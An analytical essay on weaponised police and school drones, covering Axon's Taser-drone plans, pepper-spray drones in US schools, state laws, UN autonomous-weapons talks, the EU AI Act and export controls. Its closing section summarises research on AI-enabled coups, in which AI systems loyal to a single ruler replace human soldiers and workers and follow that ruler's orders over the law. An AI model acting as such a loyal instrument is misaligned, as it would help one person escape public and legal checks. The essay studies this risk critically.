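On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, and less than three weeks after the board's vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones would sit in the ceiling, and a remote operator would use the building's cameras to find the attacker. "I believe this is how we can end school shootings," Smith said in a company video, quoted in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*.

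The board had never evaluated this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. Members also doubted that the plan would work. Many mass shooters wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's probes, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Friedman said the company proposed cutting holes in the doors.

Dastin and Dave (2022) reported in *Axon halts Taser drone work* that Axon had announced a pause on Sunday 5 June, after a board member told them the project was prompting an exodus. The nine members published their resignations the next day. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the constant camera surveillance that the plan required and wrote that many of them saw the plan's announcement as "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of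 a recent supermarket shooting in Buffalo. According to PBS, Smith had already rejected that charge in an interview with the Associated Press and said the drone idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser who had voted for the smaller trial, was among those who resigned. She told The Record that the school plan "felt fanciful" and wondered whether Axon meant to put a drone in every school in the country. Someone could therefore support a Taser drone for police standoffs but find both the school version and the way Axon announced it unacceptable.

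### Axon after the pause

Axon continued to pursue the project after the pause. At an Axon conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, while the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and a long way off. That April, Axon described armed robots as an "early concept" it still hoped to explore. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can emit a bang as loud as a rifle to distract people. According to The Markup, Axon said in its annual report for 2022–2023 that it had shipped no Taser drones, and it promised never to build lethal ones.

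The clearest sign that the school plan survived is an automated interview summary from October 2025, TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), though its wording may not be exact. According to the summary, Isner said that Axon was developing drones that would wait on school roofs, fly themselves to an attacker and use targeting software, while a police department decided whether to fire. If the summary is right, this would be an AI-aimed weapon. The summary calls the drones autonomous, but only their flight would be autonomous.

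In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest $1.2 billion in the American drone maker Skydio and become the only distributor of its drones to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) presents the deal as a way to expand the companies' business in drones that fly to emergencies. The deal is not evidence of a plan to arm the drones, but it would make Axon the seller of many police drones, and Axon could then introduce a weapon much faster than it could have in 2022.

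### Pepper-spray drones in high schools

Mithril Defense, a start-up in Austin, Texas, sells schools a drone system called Campus Guardian Angel. Its founder says the Uvalde school shooting inspired it. The drones wait in charging boxes until a staff member presses a panic button or an AI camera detects a weapon, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). A pilot then flies them to the attacker. Chief executive Justin Marston told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones start with a siren and an order to surrender, and use pepper spray if the person refuses. They can also ram people.

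The pilots work for the company and fly the drones from Austin, according to the Florida television station WSVN. The drones are therefore remote-controlled weapons, operated by private employees in another state. Axon's former board had wanted officers at the scene and a supervisor's approval for every shot. Schools that buy the Texas system depend on the judgement of a company pilot who sees the building only through cameras.

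Florida committed $557,000 to trials in the Broward, Leon and Volusia school districts. Georgia legislators were considering $550,000 for four schools in April 2026. By May, Blad (2026) was reporting in Education Week that eight schools in the two states would use state grants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted at least nine schools in July, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Some earlier publicity had suggested a much larger programme, such as the pilot of 500 drones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and Washington, D.C., that The Washington Times (2025) described in November 2025.

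The first installation was at Deltona High School, a 1,700-student school in Volusia County, Florida, that planned to install 39 drones. In January 2026, when the company was demonstrating the system in Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Florida drones should be live by the end of March, but by April the target had slipped to the autumn. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described reaching an attacker within 15 seconds as the company's aim.

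There are no results from a real attack, and the public evidence consists mainly of demonstrations in which skilled pilots fly at mannequins that do not shoot back. Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) noted in May that nobody had tried the drones in a real shooting, and Blad called them "yet-unproven". The trials are unlikely to show how many lives the drones save, because school shootings are so rare that nine schools may well run the system for decades without one. They can measure false alarms, breakdowns and how quickly a drone reaches a distant classroom, and those figures would be well worth publishing.

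Speed is a good argument for the drones. A company official told WSVN that school shootings typically last 120 seconds, so many are over before police arrive. In Uvalde, however, officers were in the building but waited more than an hour outside a classroom. Critics told The Washington Times that drones could not have solved that problem. The company says the drones can smash through windows, which might help in some buildings.

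False alarms will probably be more common than attacks. In October 2025, at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, an AI camera system without drones flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A human pilot who looks carefully should catch most such mistakes, but the company promises a response within seconds, which leaves little time to look. Pepper spray is also riskier indoors, where students with asthma may be hiding in the next room.

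Cost also matters, because nobody knows which school will need the system. Florida's funding comes to about $186,000 for each of the three schools it covers. Equipping all of the nearly 100,000 public schools in the United States at that rate would cost around $18 billion, although most are smaller than Deltona.

### A patchwork of state and local law

North Dakota was the first American state to pass a drone law that implicitly allowed less-lethal weapons. The 2015 bill's sponsor, the state legislator Rick Becker, had wanted to ban all weapons on police drones, but a police lobbyist got the ban narrowed to lethal ones. The law simply did not ban Taser drones, although journalists wrote headlines saying that North Dakota had "legalised" them. The law's main purpose was to make police get a warrant before using drones for surveillance.

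That wording does not limit less-lethal drones to armed suspects, so the statute would not stop police from dropping tear gas on a protest. In 2016, North Dakota police used tear gas, rubber bullets and water hoses on people protesting against an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation. There is no well-documented case of them using armed drones there, which suggests that a permissive law does not by itself lead police to adopt a weapon.

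Other states have stricter rules. Illinois passed a law in 2023 that lets police fly drones over some public events but bans arming the drones with lethal or non-lethal weapons. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, with narrow exceptions. Minnesota forbids police to equip drones with "weapons" but does not define the word, so a police department could try to argue that pepper spray is not a weapon.

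A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police departments to get approval from their elected governing body, usually a city council or county board, for a public policy on their military equipment. Military equipment under the law includes drones, ground robots and tear gas. The department must also report each year on how it used the equipment, and the elected body must review its approval.

In 2022 a San Francisco supervisor proposed a rule that robots must not use force against anyone. The police replaced it with a sentence allowing robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. Dallas police had set the precedent in 2016, when they killed a gunman suspected of shooting five officers dead with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's supervisors approved the policy on 29 November by eight votes to three. After a week of protest and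 national ridicule, they banned deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

AB 481 did not forbid the robots, and the supervisors at first approved the police plan to use them. But the law required the police to put that plan in writing before an emergency, which gave opponents a specific proposal to oppose. In Dallas, the police chief decided to use a robot during a standoff, and the public learned of it afterwards.

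Federal law adds few limits on armed police drones. A 2018 statute forbids operating a drone carrying a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can impose a fine of up to $25,000. The definition depends on whether the device can readily cause death or serious injury, so it is unclear if Tasers or pepper spray count. The agency also regulates only outdoor airspace, so its rules do not cover drones flown in school corridors. President Donald Trump's executive orders on drones in June 2025 dealt with manufacturing, commercial flights and defence against hostile drones, but set no standard for arming police drones.

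The most visible state action on armed drones in 2025 and 2026 was funding them. WSVN reported that Florida's legislature had authorised an expansion of the school programme. Many of the older restrictions apply to law-enforcement agencies, so a state could forbid its trained police to put pepper spray on a drone while a school hired a private company to do it. To close that gap, legislators would need to regulate the weapon regardless of who operates it.

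### Time, distance and routine use

As with Israel's drones, officers who are out of danger have less reason to shoot. They can also wait, talk and try again. Smith made this argument in the 2022 announcement, reposted by UAS Vision, calling a remote drone "far safer than sending an armed human being into a volatile setting". Axon's former board unanimously agreed that the possible benefit was serious.

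Using a Washington Post database of fatal police shootings, Axon estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40% of them, that police could probably have used an armed drone in 57%, and that the two together might prevent up to 72%. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. On these figures, drones would add at most 32 percentage points to what the handheld Taser could achieve alone. That gain depends on the drone arriving in time and its Taser working, but many police shootings are over in seconds.

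Handheld Tasers may already be improving. In Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Smith wrote that deaths from gunfire between police and the public had fallen nearly 10% from their peak, and that one large sheriff's office had cut shootings by 42%, crediting the newest Taser and better training among other things. Smith conceded that it was too early to claim that the Taser had caused the national fall. If such gains continue, they will weaken the case for the drone. The case is even weaker abroad. In the year that Friedman and colleagues cite, police killed 11 people in Germany and three in England and Wales, so an armed drone there could save very few lives and might mostly add a new way to use force.

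Opponents fear that remote weapons will make force easier to use. The operator sees a figure on a screen, shares the decision with colleagues and faces no physical risk. Friedman and colleagues worried that this could weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. Studies of whether ordinary Tasers increase the use of force have given mixed results. American courts judge police force partly by the danger an officer reasonably perceived. Since a remote operator is in no danger, the rules for remote force should logically be stricter, except when someone else's life is at risk. Police departments would have to write those stricter rules themselves.

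The other fear is that police will start using an emergency weapon for everyday work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that police repeatedly invoke the worst imaginable threat to obtain powers that they then use in ordinary policing (EFF, 2022). SWAT teams are good evidence for this. American police created them for snipers, hostage-takers and similar emergencies, but the American Civil Liberties Union examined more than 800 deployments from 2011 and 2012 and found that nearly four in five were to serve search warrants. Police promote Tasers as an alternative to guns, but have also used them on schoolchildren and on people in handcuffs.

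None of this proves that police would use Taser drones at protests. A Taser hits one person at a time, which makes it a poor tool for dispersing a crowd. Pepper spray is more worrying because it can affect several people at once. A police department that already had drones, pilots and a supplier for school emergencies would need only a change of policy to use the drones on demonstrators.

### What boards and pledges can hold back

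Axon's ethics board persuaded the company to keep face recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. As the board collapsed, the prospect of mass resignations helped to stop the drone project within days. But members can resign only once, and they had signed non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could reveal about future products.

The gains also depended on Axon continuing to agree to them. According to TBPN Digest, by October 2025 the company had become more interested in face recognition, provided that developers could remove racial bias from it. In December police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list, ending the board's best-known success after about six years.

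In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice-presidents. The company said then that the council would advise on "a limited number of products per year". In December 2025 Isner told The Motley Fool, an investment website, that the council looks at all of Axon's products. That would be an improvement, but the council remains advisory. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council, and Axon would not make its members available for interviews.

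An ethics board at one company can also do little about competitors, who may enter the market whether the company holds back or goes ahead. Axon paused its Taser drone project in 2022, and within a few years Mithril was selling schools a similar product with a different weapon. Some members of Axon's board had anticipated the opposite problem, that Axon's entry would encourage careless rivals.

A pledge by several companies might do better. In October 2022, six robot makers led by Boston Dynamics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge has some practical value because a manufacturer can refuse a sale, cancel a warranty or stop supplying software long before a court would act.

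The pledge covers much less than the headlines suggested. The six companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. None of them made the robot that Dallas police used, and the pledge does not cover purpose-built weapons. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that did not sign, had let a partner display a rifle on one of its robot dogs the year before. Signatories also lose control of a robot once they sell it. In 2024 Chinese soldiers exercised with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a model from Unitree, one of the six. Unitree denied selling to the military. That may be true, because anyone can buy its robots through a dealer.

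Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" for company ethics. Boston Dynamics seems to agree, and has supported a Massachusetts bill, first filed in 2023, that would restrict the arming of robots and drones and would also bind companies that never signed the pledge.

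## Autonomous-weapons talks, policing standards and export controls

Three kinds of international rules might provide the legal backstop that Calo wanted: a treaty on autonomous weapons, policing standards, and trade controls. The people who wrote or are writing them mostly had other weapons in mind, so it helps to apply each to the same test case.

A police drone would be an autonomous weapon if an officer set it to release tear gas whenever its software detected people pushing past a barrier outside a ministry, and nobody approved the individual drops. There is no public evidence that the police drones in Gaza, Haryana or Tirana worked this way, but companies already sell cameras that raise an alarm on their own and drones that release tear gas.

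### The November decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members. The treaty restricts particular arms through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

The CCW's latest review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol, but the United States and Russia opposed this, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

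The conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the experts a modest task. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), they must specify which existing principles of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice, and consider whether the law needs developing. Their 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, and they must agree on that recommendation by consensus too. Their first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

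The decision provides for meeting time similar to that in the American proposal. It sets the same deadline as the plan by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Schialer's plan.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
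| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. At the September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate also saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and wanted each state to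 choose its own form of human control.

Austria replied at the same meeting that another round of discussion would not settle anything. The experts had just finished three years of work on possible elements of an instrument, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes and deletions at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also describes the result as weaker than the discussions that produced it, but as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

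*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the treaty's supporters made concessions on the text over a single night in November. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3.30 a.m. neither was in the draft. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the changes described are consistent with the adopted text.

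Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is fair on procedure, since the experts previously only had to collect elements for an instrument and now have to write one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its criticism matters more, because any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes that group as states "supporting or open to" negotiations. The General Assembly can act by majority, so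 supporters could write a treaty there or outside the UN, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

### Whether a tear-gas drone is "lethal"

The talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, but under the draft definition a system still counts if people can use it in ways that only cause injury or damage objects. The definition appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working document. The word "lethal" on its own seems to leave out tear gas. Delegates argued about the word in 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts one objection, that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics. The chair kept the word but softened it through the draft definition.

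The experts agreed their final definition on 4 September 2026. It covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. In an automatic United Nations transcript, apparently from that day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function.

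If "lethal" means capable of causing death, a government could not exclude a drone from an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons simply by calling it riot-control equipment. Tear-gas canisters have killed people by striking them on the head, so a drone that drops them is arguably lethal. But almost any police weapon, including a baton, would also be lethal under this definition, so the word would exclude very little. Governments that want a narrow agreement would have good reason to resist the definition.

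The definition also leaves out attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. The chair said a specific group of targets means one the attack's planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular military formation. If they give the system only a category and it works out who belongs to it, the system still counts as autonomous.

This distinction would matter a great deal to police. A commander who orders a drone to gas the crowd outside the ministry at four o'clock has arguably chosen both the group and the time. In the test case, the officer has described a kind of behaviour and left the drone to find people who match it. That drone would fall within the definition, provided that tear gas counts as lethal.

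### A treaty that leaves out riots

The bigger obstacle is the treaty's scope. CCW members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amended text excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The scope is narrower still for members that have not accepted the amendment. The CCW therefore does not apply to drones that police use to disperse an ordinary protest, however autonomous the drones are.

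Members could include policing in a protocol on autonomous weapons, because the same amendment allows later protocols to set a different scope. But the experts' instructions concern the laws of war, and governments that reject binding limits on their armies are unlikely to accept them for their police.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans tear gas as a method of warfare, with or without a human operator. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that applied only to war would therefore add very little to the regulation of tear-gas drones. It would restrict them mainly where they are already illegal, and would not cover policing, where they may be used lawfully.

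In occupied territory, by contrast, the laws of war apply even when soldiers do police work. If the Israeli army let its turrets in the West Bank fire without a soldier's decision, a new protocol might cover them. But Israel would have to join the protocol first, and it voted against the October resolution. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) also lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the opponents of a stronger deal in November.

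The experts' rules would also be hard to extend to police. The December 2025 draft forbids attacks on civilians and directs states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Everyone at a demonstration is a civilian, so those rules, taken literally, would ban the test drone. The laws of war also let soldiers kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger, which police may never do to a suspect. A treaty covering both war and policing would need separate rules for each on whom a weapon may be used against.

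Some of the experts' other measures would suit the police well, and a police force could adopt them without waiting for a treaty. Under the September elements, states would limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, make sure systems can be switched off where feasible, and guard against *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily.

The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, renewed the case for the ban on weapons that target people. That ban would come closest to covering the test drone, because it depends on whether the target is a person, not on how badly the weapon hurts them. It would still have to cover policing.

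### The human-rights case against autonomous force

Human-rights law applies in peace as well as war, so it does not have this gap. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, starts from this point and argues that autonomous weapons would violate six rights and principles. Four of them apply most directly to police drones.

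The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect people from death or serious injury. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would fail to meet each of these requirements. It may misread a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it cannot weigh harm as a person does or talk someone into giving up. People may also behave strangely when a robot confronts them, and the robot could mistake their fear for a threat.

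The right of peaceful assembly protects nonviolent demonstrators, and police may disperse a gathering by force only in exceptional circumstances. Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could program or train an autonomous weapon to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones in every situation, or to judge how much force is appropriate. It adds that the mere threat of such weapons could deter people from protesting.

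On privacy, Human Rights Watch expects that AI-based weapons systems would need mass surveillance for their training and testing as well as their use, and it argues that this surveillance would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

The right to a remedy requires states to prosecute serious abuses and compensate victims. If software behaves unpredictably and nobody can explain why, prosecutors will struggle to convict the operator, and victims may find it hard to sue the programmer. Human Rights Watch calls this an *accountability gap*.

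The other two points are that letting a machine reduce people to data violates human dignity, and that biased software would probably harm some groups more than others.

These arguments vary in strength when the weapon releases tear gas. The strict last-resort test for lethal force would not normally apply, although the other two tests would. The privacy argument is weaker for a crude system such as the test drone, which needs to detect movement across a line. Developers could probably train it to do that without identifying anyone. Victims can often seek a remedy by suing the state itself, as the families of the Moscow hostages did in Strasbourg. The gap is more serious for criminal trials, where a court has to find a particular person at fault.

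The case against autonomous less-lethal weapons is strongest for their use on assemblies. Human Rights Watch relies partly on the limits of current technology, which is risky because AI is improving so fast. Software may well learn to recognise a person throwing a stone more reliably than a tired officer does. But better recognition would hardly matter for tear gas, because the gas also reaches everyone near the stone-thrower. Someone would still have to decide whether stopping one person justifies hurting the people around them.

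Human Rights Watch admits that human officers violate these rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people, unlike machines, can also respect others' rights and understand the consequences when they fail to. This may not persuade a protester whose local police are brutal and never punished. A machine with fixed limits might do less harm than those officers if someone trustworthy set the limits, but the government that leaves the officers unpunished would also set the limits.

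Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would apply in all circumstances, including law enforcement, and ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Such a treaty would cover the test drone. Human Rights Watch also wants it negotiated in a forum that decides by vote, and counted at least 129 countries in favour of a binding instrument. But a government can support a treaty without agreeing to include its own police, and the count does not show how many would agree to that.

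### What the resisting governments reply

Governments that oppose a ban have mostly made arguments about war. Their best-known argument is that existing law is enough. Türkiye told the experts in September that references to human judgement and control should not create new legal standards or require constant direct control of a weapon, and that their work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

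This reply is in one respect stronger for policing than for war, because human-rights law already governs every use of force by police, whatever the equipment. A court can condemn an unnecessary gassing without a special rule on drones. But courts usually act after people have been hurt. In Haryana, police flew tear-gas drones before any court had considered whether they were lawful. A clear ban would let a lawyer object when police buy equipment, before they use it.

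Russia and the United States also argue that autonomy can make force more precise. An autonomous police weapon would not panic or take revenge, and it could record the reason for every shot. These are advantages for a weapon that hits one person, but they matter much less for tear gas.

The American objection that nobody has shown a need for new limits also has some merit. There is no well-documented case of police using a fully autonomous tear-gas drone on a crowd, so a ban would be a precaution. Governments have taken such a precaution before, when they banned blinding lasers that armies had not yet used. Waiting would also make limits harder to adopt, because police forces will defend equipment they have already bought.

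### The UN's standards for policing

UN Human Rights' 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons fits the test drone better than the Geneva talks do, because it is about policing. It treats tear gas as a weapon with indiscriminate effects. Under the guidance, police should use tear gas to disperse a crowd only when less harmful means would not work, and should first warn people and give them time and a safe way to leave. They should not use it in closed spaces without good ventilation or a way out, or fire canisters at people's heads.

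Under the guidance, governments should also check whether a new weapon is lawful and have it tested independently of its maker before police use it. Such tests could settle the dispute over how accurate Israel's drones are.

There is no separate chapter on drones, so a police force has to apply the general rules to them. A drone could easily satisfy part of the rule on warnings by playing a recording and waiting five minutes. It would have much more trouble checking that the side streets are open, or noticing that people have stopped moving because someone has fallen. The rule that police should first try less harmful means is even harder to follow, because the test drone has only one means.

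The clearest UN standard on autonomy comes from the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In its 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly, the committee wrote that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during assemblies". It described these as systems that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. Because the description refers to lethal force, a government can argue, as in Geneva, that tear gas is not covered.

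Human Rights Watch quotes an earlier comment by the committee, on the right to life, which advises states not to develop or operate autonomous weapons "either in times of war or in times of peace" unless their use conforms with that right. This comment is broader in that it covers police, but it again concerns killing.

The guidance and the committee's comments do not bind governments by themselves, but the Covenant binds its members, which include India, Albania and Israel, and national courts can use the UN's standards to interpret it. The standards are therefore most useful where judges are independent and police publish their rules. Where neither is the case, an interior minister can ignore the standards with few consequences.

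### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law and applies to police. It exempts AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption does not cover ordinary law enforcement, and a system built for an army comes under the Act if police later use it. An interior ministry could try to describe crowd control as national security, but the exclusivity requirement would make that difficult if police also used the same drones for routine work.

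A system can fall within the Act and still be subject to few of its rules. The strictest rules ban a short list of practices. One is live face recognition by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. This ban would not stop the test drone, because the drone does not identify people.

The Act's next tier covers "high-risk" systems, which need safeguards such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For law enforcement, the list includes lie detectors, tools that assess evidence and software that estimates whether someone will commit a crime. It also includes several uses of biometric data, but not deciding when to use force. A drone that recognises protesters' faces would probably count as high-risk, while one that releases gas at anyone who crosses a line might not.

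This looks like an unintended gap that the EU could close. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within areas the list already covers, including law enforcement. Adding "systems that select people as targets for police force" would subject those systems to the oversight rules without reopening the whole Act. Police could still deploy systems that met the requirements, so this would not be a ban.

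The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date for uses such as policing to 2 December 2027. None of these rules bind Albania, which is still a candidate for EU membership.

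### Trade in tear gas and launchers

Countries that do not make their own equipment have to buy it, which gives the seller's government some influence. The EU's Anti-Torture Regulation, first adopted in 2005, bans trade in goods that have no practical use except execution or torture, such as spiked batons. It requires a licence to export goods that police can use lawfully but may also use for torture.

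The 2019 version of the regulation puts several chemical weapons for police in the licensed group. They include pepper-spray chemicals, hand-held sprays, remote-controlled dispensers fixed to the walls or ceilings of buildings, and "fixed or mountable equipment" that spreads an irritant over a wide area. A sprayer made to fit a drone could well come under that last description. CS is on the EU's separate list of military goods, so exporting it normally requires an arms licence.

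National authorities must refuse a licence under the Anti-Torture Regulation if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer might use the goods for torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Gassing a peaceful crowd does not always meet that description. The EU's rules on arms exports are more suitable because they require governments to refuse a licence when there is a clear risk of "internal repression". Whether a tear-gas drone is subject to the stricter test may therefore depend on which list its parts are on.

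Neither set of rules would stop an EU member's own police from using the test drone, because both govern only exports. They also do not distinguish between a device that an officer triggers and one that triggers itself. An exporter could add autonomous release to a licensed product without changing its category.

Supporters have tried to extend this approach worldwide. The EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched an alliance for torture-free trade in 2017, and in 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 81 to 20, with 44 abstentions, to study common standards. In 2023 Alice Edwards, the UN's expert on torture, called for a treaty, still only a proposal, that would ban inherently cruel equipment and control the trade in the rest.

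A shared treaty would be worth having even if it copied the EU's rules exactly. When one group of countries refuses a sale, a company elsewhere can take the order, and a treaty would leave buyers with fewer other suppliers. It would still not cover equipment that a government makes for its own police.

### Drones and software sold separately

A police force can assemble its own tear-gas drone from an ordinary camera drone, a release mechanism, gas and software, each bought from a different seller. South Africa has said that it could not regulate exports of the Skunk riot-control drone when the maker sold it without its weapon. The circuit board found in Tirana shows that a single component may reveal little about the sales behind it.

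The EU's rules on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, do not close this gap. Their drafters were worried about military use, so the rules list drones partly by how long they can fly and in what wind. A small drone below these limits may need no licence, even though it can fly long enough to cross a square.

Export controls are harder to apply to software. The human-rights clause in the EU's dual-use rules covers unlisted surveillance tools only if they are designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunications systems. Software that finds the edge of a crowd in a drone's video does not clearly meet that condition. EU governments may impose their own controls on unlisted goods for human-rights reasons, so one country could require a licence that its neighbour does not.

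Export controls could require a licence when a company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that a customer means to combine its product with a chemical weapon for use on crowds. This would be more workable than licensing every camera drone and every program that recognises people, because farmers, rescue teams and film crews use the same products and anyone can download much of the software. The Anti-Torture Regulation already goes some way towards such a rule by requiring a licence for technical help with the goods on its controlled list. An engineer who fits a listed dispenser to a foreign police drone may therefore need permission even if the drone itself does not.

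Such a rule would catch companies that advertise complete systems or help install them. It would do much less to stop a police workshop that buys the parts quietly. The gas is the easiest part to control, since it has few other uses and governments already license it, but India makes its own at Tekanpur.

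## Whether AI makes repression cheaper

Rules on police drones matter more if AI makes protest easier to suppress. It may do so because controlling a large crowd has always taken many people, and those people can refuse. Machines could do their work and would obey whoever controls them. If this argument is right, a government with a small staff and enough equipment could survive protests that would once have toppled it.

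Controlling crowds takes a lot of people. Albania reportedly had nearly 2,000 police on duty for a single march in Tirana, even with drones overhead. The rest of the argument that AI makes repression cheaper is harder to test.

### When security forces refuse

Political scientists call it *defection* when soldiers or police stop supporting the government during an uprising. Protesters are much more likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces side with them, as Dahl explains in *Military Defection* (2016).

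Security forces can defect quietly. In April 2005 Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, declared a state of emergency on television, and the country's top general was absent. People in Quito took this as a sign that the military was divided. The next day thousands rode bicycles in protest, and the army did not intervene, according to Garrido and Roncken (2020). In Bolivia in 2019, by contrast, police openly joined the protesters.

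The evidence on defection is mixed when researchers lump all its forms together. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, and that desertion and switching sides are more common when the campaign is violent. Automation most obviously threatens shirking, because drones would replace officers who can arrive late or aim over people's heads when they dislike an order, without openly disobeying it.

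However, rulers could secure loyalty long before AI. A presentation from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC, 2016) gives Syria as an example. Alawites made up about 11% of the population but held more than 90% of the senior security and officer posts, and they supported a state their own group dominated. The military split during the uprising that began in 2011, but Bashar al-Assad, who also had Russian and Iranian help, stayed in power until December 2024.

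Kingma Neu (2018) describes how dictators guard against coups by promoting officers for loyalty and dividing the military into competing factions, which breeds discontent and makes the military less effective. Dahl found that defection is more likely under rulers who have used a broad set of these protections. Machines can't resent being passed over for promotion, so a ruler might be able to rely on them without causing this discontent.

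Counting refusals alone is a poor way to measure how much the fear of refusal restrains governments, because a ruler who expects soldiers to disobey may never send them out. Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, therefore examined both rulers' decisions to deploy the army and what soldiers did afterwards, using more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries.

### Replacing the people

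The most developed argument for worrying about obedient machines concerns coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that could do all of these jobs might be loyal to one person. A ruler could then ignore strikes as well as mutinies, because machines would do the strikers' work too.

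They said in April 2025 that this would require AI capabilities "far beyond those we see today". They also do not expect AI to be loyal to a leader by default, since there would be pressure to make it follow the law. They fear that a head of state could overcome that pressure in a crisis, or that designers would not make clear what the AI should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law.

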